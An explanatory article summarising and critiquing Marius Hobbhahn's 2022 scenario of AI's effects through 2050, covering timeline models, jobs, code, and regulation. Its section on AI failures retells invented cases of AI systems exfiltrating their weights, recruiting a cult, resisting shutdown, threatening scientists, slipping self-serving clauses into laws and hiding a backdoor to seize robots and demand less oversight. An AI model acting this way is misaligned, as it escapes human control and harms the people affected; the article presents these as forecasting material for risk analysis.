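# Marius Hobbhahn's "The next decades might be wild": a 2022 scenario of life with advancing AI

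## What the post is and when it assumes transformative AI will arrive

*The next decades might be wild* is a speculative story about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, published it on 15 December 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. The story runs from 2022 to beyond 2050 and describes how work, politics and private life might change if transformative AI (TAI) arrived in the 2030s. TAI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Hobbhahn was then writing about AI forecasting and AI safety, and has since co-founded Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour.

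Forecasts of TAI usually come as a probability distribution with a median year, and Hobbhahn found it hard to turn a median year into a world he could picture. So he wrote a vignette, a concrete story told a few years at a time. The writer projects a capability a few years ahead, asks how society would change if the projection held, and repeats the exercise from there. Hobbhahn credits the idea to "What 2026 looks like", a story about the coming years of AI that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021, and to a vignette workshop guided by Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher on AI trends. Kokotajlo commented that the post was exactly the sort of thing he had hoped to inspire, though he had "massive disagreements" with the content.

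Hobbhahn thought he had learned things from working in small steps that he had not learned from a probability curve. Before, he had given little thought to which regulations might pass, or to how messy a world with many AIs would be, where people keep modifying a model until its descendants no longer behave like the original. Working in steps also made exponential growth easier for him to believe. The idea of more human-level AIs than humans by 2045 sounded "absolutely bonkers" to him on its own, but much less so after he had worked through the steps leading to it.

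That last benefit should make readers a little wary, because a chain of plausible steps is less plausible than any one of them. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the whole chain has about an 11% chance. Hobbhahn said he had low confidence in the exact scenario, but he thought the world he described would be worth thinking about even if progress ran at a fifth of the speed and only 10% of the story resembled reality.

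The story has four periods:

- **Until 2030:** developers build prototypes and powerful narrow systems, which mostly people who follow AI adopt.
- **2030 to 2040:** companies deploy AI on a mass scale and the economy transforms.
- **2040 to 2050:** AI begins to outperform humans in general, where before it did so task by task.
- **After 2050:** there are more AGIs than humans, and humans have effectively given up control, with results that could be extremely good or extremely bad.

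AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that human professionals do.

### Six claims about the past

Before the story starts, Hobbhahn sets out six claims about technology up to 2022. The first is that technology disrupts societies quickly, often within a few decades of its introduction, and that newer technologies spread faster than older ones (smartphones faster than cars). The second is that AI was already useful for predicting how proteins fold, recognising images and forecasting sales. Companies could make money from it without any further breakthrough, so he thought another "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest, was unlikely. The third concerns the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Researchers first used it mainly for text and then found that it also worked for vision, robotics and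 much else, which had not been true of earlier designs.

The fourth claim is that people had begun to use AI to build AI. Language models were helping programmers, and some papers reported systems that improved themselves, though Hobbhahn suspected those papers overstated their results. The fifth is that investment and interest showed no sign of ending. By his rough estimate, the number of papers on AI and machine learning was doubling every two to three years, compared with about 13 years for scientific papers in general. The last is that progress kept surprising people, with examples including chess programs, protein folding and image generators.

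The sixth claim supports a fast timeline less strongly than the others. Hobbhahn points out that robotics had fallen short of most expectations and concludes that people are bad at forecasting and should be less certain. On its own, greater uncertainty widens the range of dates in both directions. His expectation of unusually fast progress depends on the further assumption that the drivers of progress would keep growing as they had.

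Hobbhahn wrote that someone in 1990 or 2000 would have found it wild to hear that computers and smartphones would outnumber people by 2020, and that "more human-level AIs than humans in 2050" might sound wild for the same reason. A commenter called titotal objected that by 1990 about 20% of the British market already had personal computers and that Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was well known. Anyone who had followed it would not have been very surprised in 1990, though someone in 1980 would have been. Hobbhahn accepted this and added a note to the post changing the span for computers from 30 years to 40. He still wanted to know what experts and the public had expected back then, which is a fair question, since a trend can be visible without many people drawing the conclusion. The correction weakens the comparison, because the story allows 28 years,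 from 2022 to 2050, for human-level AIs to outnumber people, and a 40-year precedent would put that in the 2060s.

### The model behind the date

The story assumes a median date of about 2036 for TAI. Hobbhahn took this date from his own revision of the biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra developed at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Cotra presented the model in *Draft report on AI timelines*, which she dated July 2020 and posted on LessWrong that September. She asked in which year a developer might be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, divides this question into two parts in an explainer: how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, and when somebody could pay for it.

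For the first half, Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). There is no one right way to count this, so she used six estimates, called anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, with a median of about 10^28 FLOP after adjustments. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters (adjustable internal numbers) as the human genome has bytes, and comes to about 10^33 FLOP. For comparison, training PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

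The remaining three anchors, to which she gave most of the weight, start from the size of a neural network that runs on roughly as much computation as a brain. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gives the formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the finished model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra set F at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14. K and α are constants that describe how the need for training data grows with P. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. That might be seconds for a chatbot and years for a skill like running a company. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty,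 and she split it into short, medium and long versions centred on about 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP.

When a developer can afford to train transformative AI depends on three trends: better algorithms reduce the computation a task needs, hardware gets cheaper, and developers spend more. Cotra assumed that spending on a single training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. Her median estimate was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

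In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Hobbhahn kept this structure but changed the inputs. He stressed that he had collected his disagreements before concluding that they shortened timelines, and that he would have argued for longer timelines if they had supported that. He gave three versions: a best guess, an aggressive one, and a personal view that allows for wars, pandemics and other things outside the model.

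| | Aggressive | Best guess | Personal view | Cotra, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years for algorithms to double in efficiency | 1 to 1.3 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 2 to 3.5 |
| Years for hardware to double in value for money | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Computation of the running model, relative to the brain | 0.1 times | 0.3 times | 0.6 times | 10 times |
| Weight on lifetime anchor | 16% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
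| Weight on short / medium / long horizon | 40 / 20 / 10% | 24 / 35 / 17% | 30 / 31 / 13% | 20 / 30 / 15% |
| Weight on evolution anchor | 3% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| Weight on genome anchor | 1% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10th percentile | before 2025 | about 2025 | about 2028 | about 2032 |
| **Median** | **about 2032** | **about 2036** | **about 2041** | **about 2052** |
| 75th percentile | about 2038 | about 2052 | about 2058 | about 2085 |

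Three changes account for most of the difference between Hobbhahn's estimate and Cotra's. He assumed that algorithms would improve faster, partly because transformers seemed to be improving faster than the image models behind Cotra's estimate, and partly because she had left out the software that gets more from each chip and the help that AI gives to AI research. He lowered the computation a model needs relative to the brain because he thought humans learn inefficiently, since a person cannot read a million books in parallel and a brain has to run on very little energy. He also removed most of the weight from the evolution and genome anchors, because modern training methods search far more efficiently than evolution did and he saw no good reason why bytes in a genome should correspond to parameters in a network. Only his belief that hardware progress would slow moved the estimate to a later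 date, and he eventually decided that he had probably been wrong about it.

By a rough calculation, lowering one of these inputs, the computation needed to run the model, from 10 times the brain's to about a third of the brain's brings the date forward by about five years. That is a 32-fold cut, or five doublings. At Hobbhahn's best-guess rates, algorithms supply about 0.7 doublings a year and hardware about 0.36, so together they take a little under five years to deliver five doublings. This estimate ignores growth in spending, which would make the doublings come sooner and the difference in dates smaller. It also assumes that training computation falls in proportion to the computation needed to run the model. In Cotra's formula, a smaller model also needs less training data, so under the neural-network anchors training computation falls by more than 32-fold.

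The story uses the model's median date of 2036, five years earlier than Hobbhahn's personal view. This is the year by which there is an even chance that somebody could train transformative AI, not that somebody has built it or put it to work. Hobbhahn guessed that engineering, training and economic effect would take up to four more years, which puts the median between 2036 and 2040. He expected danger to come before economic transformation, because an AI system can do serious harm with less capability than it needs to transform an economy. He would not have been very surprised if AI caused more than $100 billion of damage as early as 2033.

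### How biological anchors has fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) revisited Cotra's report with five years of data and found that she was right on the main point, that AI would improve mainly through more computation and at a measurable pace, but that her date was about twenty years too late. His numbers come from John Crox, who in 2025 checked a successor to Cotra's model against Epoch AI's figures. "Effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, was forecast to grow 3.6-fold a year but grew 10.7-fold. The forecasts for spending and hardware prices were close. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year when Cotra had expected about 30%.

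Cotra acknowledged that she had spent the least time on this part. Her main source found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for TAI because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, while nobody could yet aim directly at TAI. According to Alexander, later work showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's.

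Alexander credits Hobbhahn with guessing that algorithms would improve faster, while noting that he had two more years of data. He also quotes Hobbhahn's warning that the model's forecasts were too certain because it used fixed numbers for uncertain rates of progress. Hobbhahn deserves the credit, but his correction was small. A doubling every 1.3 to 1.6 years means growth of 54% to 70% a year, and the 1.3-year figure is the 16 months in Cotra's source before she adjusted it. The measured rate is threefold a year, a doubling in under eight months, which is faster than even Hobbhahn's aggressive version. When Crox put the measured rates into the successor model, it gave 2030 for AGI. Hobbhahn's own median had already moved to 2030 or earlier by December 2023.

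Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the estimates, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out. Hobbhahn's cuts to the evolution and genome anchors therefore probably changed his median less than his assumption of faster algorithmic progress did.

The comparison with the brain has a more serious problem. In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander passed on an objection that was new to him, from a reader named David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated how far the algorithms of 2020 lagged behind the brain by comparing human inventions with nature's, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the state of machine learning in 2020. Hobbhahn replaced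 her figure with one about thirty times lower, but his reasons, that humans learn slowly and brains use little energy, would have applied equally in 2000.

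## How AI changes work, the economy and daily life in the story

In *The next decades might be wild*, AI takes over computer work first and manual work about ten years later. Most of the economic and social consequences follow from that order. Programmers and office workers have to adapt in the 2020s, and plumbers and mechanics in the 2030s. By the 2040s, machines can do everything most people can do, better and more cheaply.

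### Digital work until 2030

The most visible product of the 2020s is the personal assistant, a language model adjusted for everyday use. People first use it to look things up, as they do with Google. Then it takes over parts of dull tasks, such as drafting emails, scheduling appointments and filling in spreadsheets. By the end of the decade it is as ordinary as Google was in 2022. Some users worry about handing over so much private data, but they stop worrying when they see how much time they save.

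AI reliably more than doubles a programmer's output, and people who never learned to program start producing decent code. Before the decade ends, AI writes more than 90% of all code and humans have given up close control of most of it, though programming is still a well-paid profession. Artists work much as programmers do, describing what they want and making the final changes themselves, and only the rich still buy art made from scratch. AI can also turn a written prompt into a coherent, realistic 30-minute video.

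Hobbhahn expected AI to bring major breakthroughs in biology, physics, mathematics and computer science. In a scene set in 2029, physicists get a useful insight by asking a specialised model for a "Nobel prize-worthy finding", and none of their colleagues finds this strange. He was most excited about drug design, where AI proposes new medicines and predicts their side effects. But testing and approving a drug takes years, so most patients see no benefit until the 2030s.

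Most of the decade's inventions spread slowly in the story. Organisations in most industries use some AI, but only about 5% of companies are built mainly around it, and most users are at least middle class and often live in richer countries. Robots are further behind. They work well in simulation but fail in real buildings and streets. Self-driving trucks can handle motorways but not the first and last miles of a delivery. Sport, festivals, houses and aeroplanes stay roughly as they were.

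### Robots, large firms and pay in the 2030s

In the 2030s engineers get robots to do in the real world what they could already do in simulation. Trades that had looked safe are now automated, as office work was before them. At first an experienced worker supervises the robots, but after some years they work unsupervised. Many business owners would prefer to keep their staff, but those who keep them go bankrupt, because their competitors' machines make fewer mistakes and need no breaks or salary.

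A few large AI companies gain the most. They invest their profits from the 2020s in data, computing equipment and talented staff, which gives them better models and then more profit. Small leads are worth a lot. If most companies sell a model as capable as an average bachelor's student, and one releases a model as capable as an average PhD student, customers will pay a lot for the better one, and a company a year behind may lose the whole market. Start-ups with a good product sometimes sell themselves to a large company, but more often the large company copies the product and drives them out of the market. Countries that developed powerful AI first also pull ahead of the others, and their voters refuse to send more aid abroad, although living standards in poorer countries still rise.

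Pay also diverges between people who use AI well and people who do not. Hobbhahn's example is an employer who would rather pay $10,000 an hour to one person who knows how to get the most out of AI than $100 an hour to each of 100 experts. The total wages are the same, so the employer must be getting more or better work from the one person.

It is less clear why that person could charge so much. Earlier in the story, ordinary users mostly stop needing "prompt engineering", the craft of wording requests to a model, because larger models understand plain requests. Hobbhahn makes an exception for niche and very complicated questions, which the $10,000 worker presumably handles. But if models keep getting easier to use, more people can do this job and its price should fall. More of the money would then go to the companies that own the models, and the main divide would be between owners and everyone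 else.

### Growth, friendship and status after 2040

In 2040, AI pushes the world economy's annual growth to 10% for the first time. At that rate the economy doubles in about seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3% growth. AI does more than half of the world's work by economic value during the 2040s, and nearly all of it after 2050.

Economic growth of 10% comes late, given what Hobbhahn has already described. By the end of the 2030s, there is an AI for any task a human expert could do after decades of training, and it works a hundred times faster and much more cheaply. Robots have taken over much of the physical work. An economy with so much cheap expert labour should already be growing very fast, unless companies take years to adopt the technology. Hobbhahn expected slow adoption, so the date for 10% growth depends heavily on that assumption.

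Private life changes more gradually. By 2030 most children have virtual friends as well as human ones. Some parents find this dystopian, but most go along with it and buy their child a "bob-the-builder friend bot". By the 2040s adults talk to artificial friends for hours every day. They know these friends are AIs but notice the difference less and less. People meet in virtual reality wearing suits with touch sensors, so a hug from someone on another continent feels like any other hug. Many people fall in love with AIs, some without knowing it. Dating sites add artificial partners to widen the choice without telling users, who are enjoying themselves too much to check. Nobody can establish whether these systems feel anything, but more and more people demand rights for them.

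In Hobbhahn's scenario, the loss of work hurts most in the 2030s. Experienced specialists find that a machine given simple instructions can do the job that gave them status, meaning and a high income. Younger people adapt more easily, but some train for years and see a machine take over their field just before they enter it. The 2040s are much more cheerful. Many people have stopped working and spend their time with friends, at parties or playing video games, and those who still work are improving AI, making it safer or applying it.

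Hobbhahn does not explain how people who have stopped working get an income. In his 2020s, AI companies are hard to tax because they can move to whichever country offers the best terms, and in his 2030s, voters in rich countries refuse to share the gains with poor countries. Something must have changed by the 2040s for everybody who has lost a job to live comfortably. In a later review of his own post, he sounded less cheerful and still expected "rampant automation of labor" to displace many people and take away their sense of meaning.

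### The dispute over jobs

Jakub Kraus, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *The next decades might be wild*, asked why all this automation does not cause mass unemployment. Hobbhahn replied that he did not expect narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks, to cause it, but that the more general AI became, the harder it would be to justify employing a human.

Another commenter, Brian Adams, thought that people had worried about this since the Industrial Revolution and had always been wrong. Technology creates jobs that nobody can imagine beforehand, he wrote, such as helping companies rank higher in search engines. By his account, Walmart did not lay off its cashiers when it moved to self-checkout, and instead launched a service that brings shopping out to customers' cars. He also argued that as the things AI can do become cheap, people spend more on what it cannot do,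 and the workers who provide that earn more. In his view, jobs could disappear only if AI supplied practically everything people want, and then nobody would need a job.

Kraus gave several reasons why AI might be different. Workers had decades to adjust to the industrial revolutions, but less than three years passed between GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and ChatGPT. AI is also unusually good at working without a person, and one advance in language models can improve performance at many kinds of work at once. Some of the new jobs would need skills that take years to learn, so truck drivers could not easily retrain as AI researchers. Kraus admitted that electricity and computers were general technologies too, and that new manual jobs would appear. He thought the real disagreement was about how quickly people can adapt and how quickly AI will improve.

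Adams is right that there will be work as long as people want something that AI cannot provide, but that work might not pay well. He thought that massage and truck driving were safer from AI than programming. If AI took over most office work, many more people would look for such jobs, and wages could fall even while demand rose. Abundance in the world as a whole also does not provide an income to someone who has lost a job and owns no part of an AI company. Kraus similarly warned that poor countries might miss out on many of the benefits for years.

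Hobbhahn's distinction between narrow and general AI helps explain how the historical pattern could break. When a narrow system takes over a job and a new kind of job appears, people do the new job until somebody builds another system for it. A general system could do the new job from the first day. However, the narrow systems in Hobbhahn's 2030s already cover every task an expert can do. Together they would displace people about as thoroughly as a general system, so his 2030s should have a good deal of unemployment unless slow adoption prevents it.

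Hobbhahn thought that once AI could do all the work, the problem with unemployment would be people's attitude to it, not the economics. People deeply believe that work is good because it contributes to society, and he guessed that they would need at least another decade to accept living without work.

### More code, and perhaps worse code

Hobbhahn expected the amount of code to grow enormously and its quality to fall because humans could not check it all. AI would also write most of the tests, and people would be somewhat reassured when the code passed them.

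David Manheim, another commenter, strongly doubted this. He argued that human code is mediocre because improving it costs more in programmers' time than a company gains in the short term, so large systems carry millions of often unnecessary lines. Because AI makes that time cheap, he expected it to write tighter, simpler code and to rewrite old code that has become hard to maintain. He also expected it to be far better than people at writing well-documented tests and at writing code that a computer can verify as correct, which people can write only "slowly and painfully". Hobbhahn had not thought of this and called it plausible.

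Manheim shows that good code becomes affordable, but a company can also spend the savings on more code, and many will if customers pay for new features and rarely notice tidy code. His point about verification is stronger, because a proof covers every case within its assumptions, including those nobody thought to test. But somebody still has to state correctly what the program should do, or the proof is of little use.

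The share of code written by AI can grow quickly, as it has at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's production systems as of May 2026, up from a few per cent in February 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, added that Anthropic's leadership put the share above 90% when scripts and experimental code are included. Montoro's (2026) *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* reports, citing the company's prospectus for going public, that Claude was writing more than 90% of its code by September.

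Anthropic reached Hobbhahn's 90% more than three years before his deadline. But his forecast covered all code worldwide, and a company that sells a coding tool probably uses it more than others do. Anthropic also found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025, though a project counts even if the agent writes only a little of its code. Worldwide, the forecast looks on course and could well come true early.

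The forecast that AI would more than double a programmer's output also seems to have come true early at Anthropic, although the size of the gain is uncertain. The Next Web reported that the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When the company polled 130 research staff, however, the median estimate was a roughly fourfold increase in their output. The staff were judging their own productivity and work for the company that makes the tool, so the true gain may be smaller.

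The prospectus gives a much higher figure, more than 45 times the 2024 level of daily code per engineer. Either the amount of code grew more than fivefold within a few months or the two figures measure different things. Montoro points out that the company does not specify what it counts as a contribution.

The gap between eight times the code and four times the output suggests that the average line of code is worth less than it used to be, which fits Hobbhahn's worry. The code is not necessarily worse, though, because engineers may also write good programs for small chores that were not worth automating before code became so easy to produce.

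Hobbhahn's forecast that people without a coding background would produce decent code is harder to assess. Anthropic studied the more demanding question of whether such people can direct a coding agent through complex technical work. It analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026, and reported early signals but not a full answer.

### The other forecasts for 2030

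Hobbhahn expected new AI companies to grow extremely fast and the makers of assistants to reach large valuations. Both happened early. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times the $1.16 billion it took in a year earlier (Rijo, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, 2026). Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026).

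In the 2030s of the story, the large AI companies are "basically printing money" and can pay for training runs that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic, by contrast, lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Non-cash accounting charges made up $72.4 billion of this, leaving a loss of about $8 billion. But the 2030s are still several years away, and revenue that grows fourteenfold in a year could quickly overtake costs.

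Revenue on this scale also suggests that his account of adoption is too slow. In the story, mass adoption comes only in the 2030s, but enthusiasts alone probably wouldn't spend $16.3 billion with one company in six months. Still, a fairly small number of businesses with large bills could account for much of that revenue.

Other forecasts cannot be checked yet, because Hobbhahn placed the 30-minute videos towards the end of the decade and the benefits of new medicines for most patients in the 2030s. His claim that 5% of companies would be "based primarily on AI" may never be testable, because he did not define the phrase. For example, a bank that runs its customer service and fraud checks on AI might or might not count.

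The robot forecast is unusual because it predicts a failure, that robots will not work reliably in most real-world situations before 2030. Events could prove Hobbhahn wrong at any time before then, but nobody can confirm that he was right until the decade is over. In his later review, he still expected AI to take over the digital world years before the physical one, but no more than five to ten. On that view, plumbers and mechanics would have at most ten years longer than programmers to prepare.

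## Why AI failures grow and governments do not stop them in the story

In *The next decades might be wild*, AI does more damage with each decade. At first, most of the damage comes from criminals, careless users and badly chosen objectives, but from the 2030s on, more and more comes from AI systems that try to gain power. Governments know about these failures but never do enough to stop them, largely because AI earns so much money when it works.

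### From bad advice to hostage-taking

Before 2030, deliberate misuse of AI costs more than accidents. Criminals use coding models to break into hospitals and banks whose security software is out of date, and the stolen information costs billions of dollars. Scammers fool old people with convincing fake evidence, and authoritarian governments fabricate recordings and documents to convict their opponents. Accidents cause hundreds of millions of dollars in property damage.

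Many of these accidents involve specification gaming, in which an AI scores well on its stated objective but misses the purpose behind it. Start-ups train models to sort job applications, which learn to favour people who list old programming languages because senior applicants tend to list them. Recommendation systems find people with a shopping addiction and show them advertisements late at night. The victims seldom find out. A rejected applicant cannot tell that the filter was at fault, and the company gains nothing by checking for such errors.

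Other accidents happen because people trust AI too much. Bank staff see a language model fill in simple spreadsheets correctly, so they give it harder ones and do not check the results. The wrong credit ratings ruin some families. Tired doctors overlook a drug name or dose that is slightly off in AI output. Users copy false statements from AI onto websites, where later models learn from them.

Jens Brandt, who commented on *The next decades might be wild*, doubted that AI would do worse than people at spreadsheets, medicine and law. He wrote that the human standard was "already pretty dismal", but that we are used to trusting whoever holds the job. He may well be right about the average number of errors. However, if many banks replace their clerks with the same model, they may all wrongly turn down the same people, instead of making different mistakes as the clerks did.

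In the scenario's 2020s, a YouTuber trains a model on Nazi texts and connects it to Twitter to make an entertaining video. By the sixth morning, a prominent right-wing figure has shared one of its posts. While the owner sleeps, the bot takes more than 10,000 actions, insults over 1,000 people and incites violence. The owner apologises and goes to prison for a couple of years.

Something similar happened in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler in posts on X. Hobbhahn had expected big developers to be fairly careful and smaller players to be reckless, but Grok was a large company's main product. xAI apologised, and within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with it worth up to $200 million. This fits Hobbhahn's view that such scandals pass quickly, although offensive posts are weak evidence of how people would react to deaths.

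In the 2030s, hackers steal a drug company's AI model and publish it in the name of democracy. Unknown people then use it to make a pathogen, which they release at Dubai airport. About 1,000 people die before the outbreak ends, and a slightly different pathogen could have killed up to two billion.

Some other disasters of the 2030s have no human culprit. An AI personal assistant tries and fails to reach its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, over the internet. It then messages isolated people who live near its data centre, apparently to found a cult that would get the weights for it. Investigators take a year to work this out, and hundreds of followers still believe the model was conscious. A medical AI assigned to extend human life threatens its scientists, hacks a computing cluster and looks for experimental subjects online. It resists every attempt to switch it off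 until people destroy the building.

These are cases of power-seeking, or acting to gain resources, access or influence because they help with almost any goal. The medical AI has an admirable goal, but more computers and volunteers would speed up its research, and it cannot do any research once somebody has switched it off. Hobbhahn shows the same change in lawmaking. In the 2020s an overworked staffer pastes paragraphs from a language model into a draft law, and nothing bad happens. In the 2030s the AI systems that draft laws slip in convoluted clauses that would give them more influence some years later.

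Hobbhahn imagines that research on alignment, or making AI pursue the goals its developers or users intend, improves. Its methods get a model 99% of the way, but the last 1% is very hard. By the 2040s, the remaining misalignment is enough to cause a catastrophe in a single city. An AI that controls robots hides a backdoor in a plan, and its human overseer signs the plan without reading it. The AI turns its robots into an army, takes members of high society hostage and demands more robots, more computing power and less oversight. It kills the police unit that tries to free them. Programmers take months to find a way to turn it off. The robots' memories are then wiped, and they return to work the next day. By the end of the decade, AIs are taking over banks and local governments, and some have killed thousands of people.

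### Why nobody stops it

Hobbhahn explains the lack of action mainly through incentives. He compares every AI system of the 2040s to a biased coin that brings either a profit of $100 billion or a small disaster. A company keeps the profit while other people bear the damage, so it is happy to flip the coin.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of earning its owner $100 billion and a 20% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected profit is $80 billion and the expected damage is $200 billion, so on average society loses $120 billion. If the owner pays only a tenth of the damage, however, its expected cost is $20 billion and it comes out $60 billion ahead. (This leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay, which would make the bet somewhat better for society.)

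With these numbers, the company would refuse the bet only if it had to pay more than 40% of the damage. Courts cannot collect more than a company owns, so one worth less than $400 billion would take the bet even if the law made it liable for everything. A one-in-five chance of losing all it has would cost it less than $80 billion on average. To stop such a company, a government would have to inspect or forbid dangerous systems in advance.

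Competition makes voluntary caution expensive. In the 2020s of the story, small companies that spend money on safety go under because their rivals do not. Governments could make everybody follow the same rules, but Hobbhahn gives several reasons why they fail to:

- Lawmakers fear losing jobs and tax revenue if AI companies move abroad.
- Officials are so busy with scams, privacy, discrimination and disputes over liability that they never pass any foundational law.
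- AI safety becomes a partisan issue. The left wants it to be about inequality and access, and the right about cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and the freedom of companies. A bill that was meant to have AIs tested before release ends up covering all of these.
- News of even billions of dollars in damage lasts only a few days.

The threat to move abroad is probably the weakest of these. A country can regulate what a company sells to its citizens wherever the company is based, as the European Union does with its AI Act, so a company could escape the rules only by giving up that market. By the 2030s, the companies in Hobbhahn's scenario also depend on enormous infrastructure that they could not easily move.

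In the story, much of the public demands AI regulation in the 2030s, which Hobbhahn compares to the demand to regulate banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments respond with laws that achieve almost nothing, because AI is hard to define in law, regulators have close ties to the companies, and nobody wants to shut down a "free money printer".

But the comparison with banks weakens his argument. After 2008, the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a major reform of financial regulation, and international rules made banks hold more capital. Banks could not prevent these reforms even though they were rich and well connected. However, the reforms came only after a crisis that had hurt millions of voters, and a comparable crisis with AI might be harder to recover from.

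### Would people forget so quickly?

One LessWrong commenter disagreed with Hobbhahn and thought that the public would worry more about harm from AI, that governments are stronger relative to companies, and that government responses would be less misdirected. The commenter also found it notable that Hobbhahn was pessimistic about both public concern and government, since the two are fairly independent. But Hobbhahn needs to be right about only one of them, because a government may achieve little if nobody is worried or if it is too weak or incompetent to act on the public's worries.

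Stefan Schubert, a researcher in the effective altruism community, objected to the idea that people would forget an AI disaster as they forget an oil spill. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023) quotes his reasoning. He argued that people understand oil spills, and that one spill does not make them expect more and more spills. AI is unfamiliar and becomes more capable each year, so he thought harm from it would alarm people much more.

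Schubert had earlier written about "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to predict that people will not react to a coming disaster when in fact they would. According to *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, a 2016 LessWrong post, people are more likely to sleepwalk when a catastrophe arrives too fast or when it is unclear whether it will come. Neither condition fits the attack in Dubai, because the world has time to respond and the deaths have already happened.

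History also makes that part of the story hard to believe. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and Congress passed a bioterrorism law the following year. The country was unusually alert because the September 11 attacks had just happened, but it still seems unlikely that a man-made pathogen could kill 1,000 people at an international airport and drop out of the news after a week.

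Barnett used Hobbhahn's story as an example of a wider mistake he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". His evidence came from 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain hosted an international summit, Congress held a hearing, and leading scientists warned that AI might cause human extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had very little effect on the economy, so Barnett expected regulation to become stricter as AI became more powerful. He gave a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035. Developers might have to test a model in a simulation, for example, or have a separate "lie detector" model check its answers.

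Barnett was less confident that the rules would be good, and on this point his view was fairly close to Hobbhahn's. He worried more about hasty laws than about a lack of laws, and gave the example of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which banned people from bypassing copy protection even when the copying itself was legal.

Several commenters on Barnett's essay on LessWrong objected that AI safety advocates had worked hard for the policies of 2023, and that without this work governments might have done much less. Another commenter suggested looking at China, where worries about extinction had less influence but the government had still regulated deepfakes, recommendation algorithms and generative AI. The European Union had also drafted its AI Act before such worries were widespread. This is good evidence that governments will regulate AI without much prompting, but weaker evidence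 about whether they will regulate the most dangerous systems. The same commenter thought that key parts of Biden's order did come from people worried about extinction.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Harrison Durland asked readers of Barnett's essay for evidence on how often this much political talk leads to real action. He feared that governments would delay and water down their plans, then move on to the next crisis. Another commenter was more hopeful because Britain's new AI Safety Institute planned to test models for a kind of deception that no one had yet clearly observed. He expected the institute to work with organisations such as Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn had co-founded.

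Later events partly supported both sides. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which shows how easily a government can undo an early response. But the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and in 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In Hobbhahn's story, governments fail to pass any foundational legislation before 2030, and the AI Act alone makes that look too pessimistic. It is much less certain that any of these laws would stop a very profitable and dangerous system.

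Public attention has not simply faded, either. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* describes spreading protests against data centres and says AI feels much more prominent than it did six months earlier. The discussion with the policy researcher Anton Leicht covers why even a little unemployment caused by AI could upend national politics. Lost jobs and new data centres affect voters directly, so these issues could keep AI on the agenda after people have forgotten a particular accident. But a law that protects jobs or limits data centres will not necessarily make AI systems safer.

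### A worried public that still cannot stop it

A later scenario by Hobbhahn includes the much greater public concern that Schubert expected, but this concern does not lead to adequate laws. *Catastrophe through chaos* (2025) describes his median scenario for an AI catastrophe, which he distinguished from his median scenario overall. In it, most people are acutely aware of AI, and the typical citizen dislikes it. But only a few people in companies, governments and the military have any influence over AI, and the political will that exists is mostly about lost jobs. The United States passes no major law on the safety of the most advanced models, and European rules are too watered down to prevent a catastrophe.

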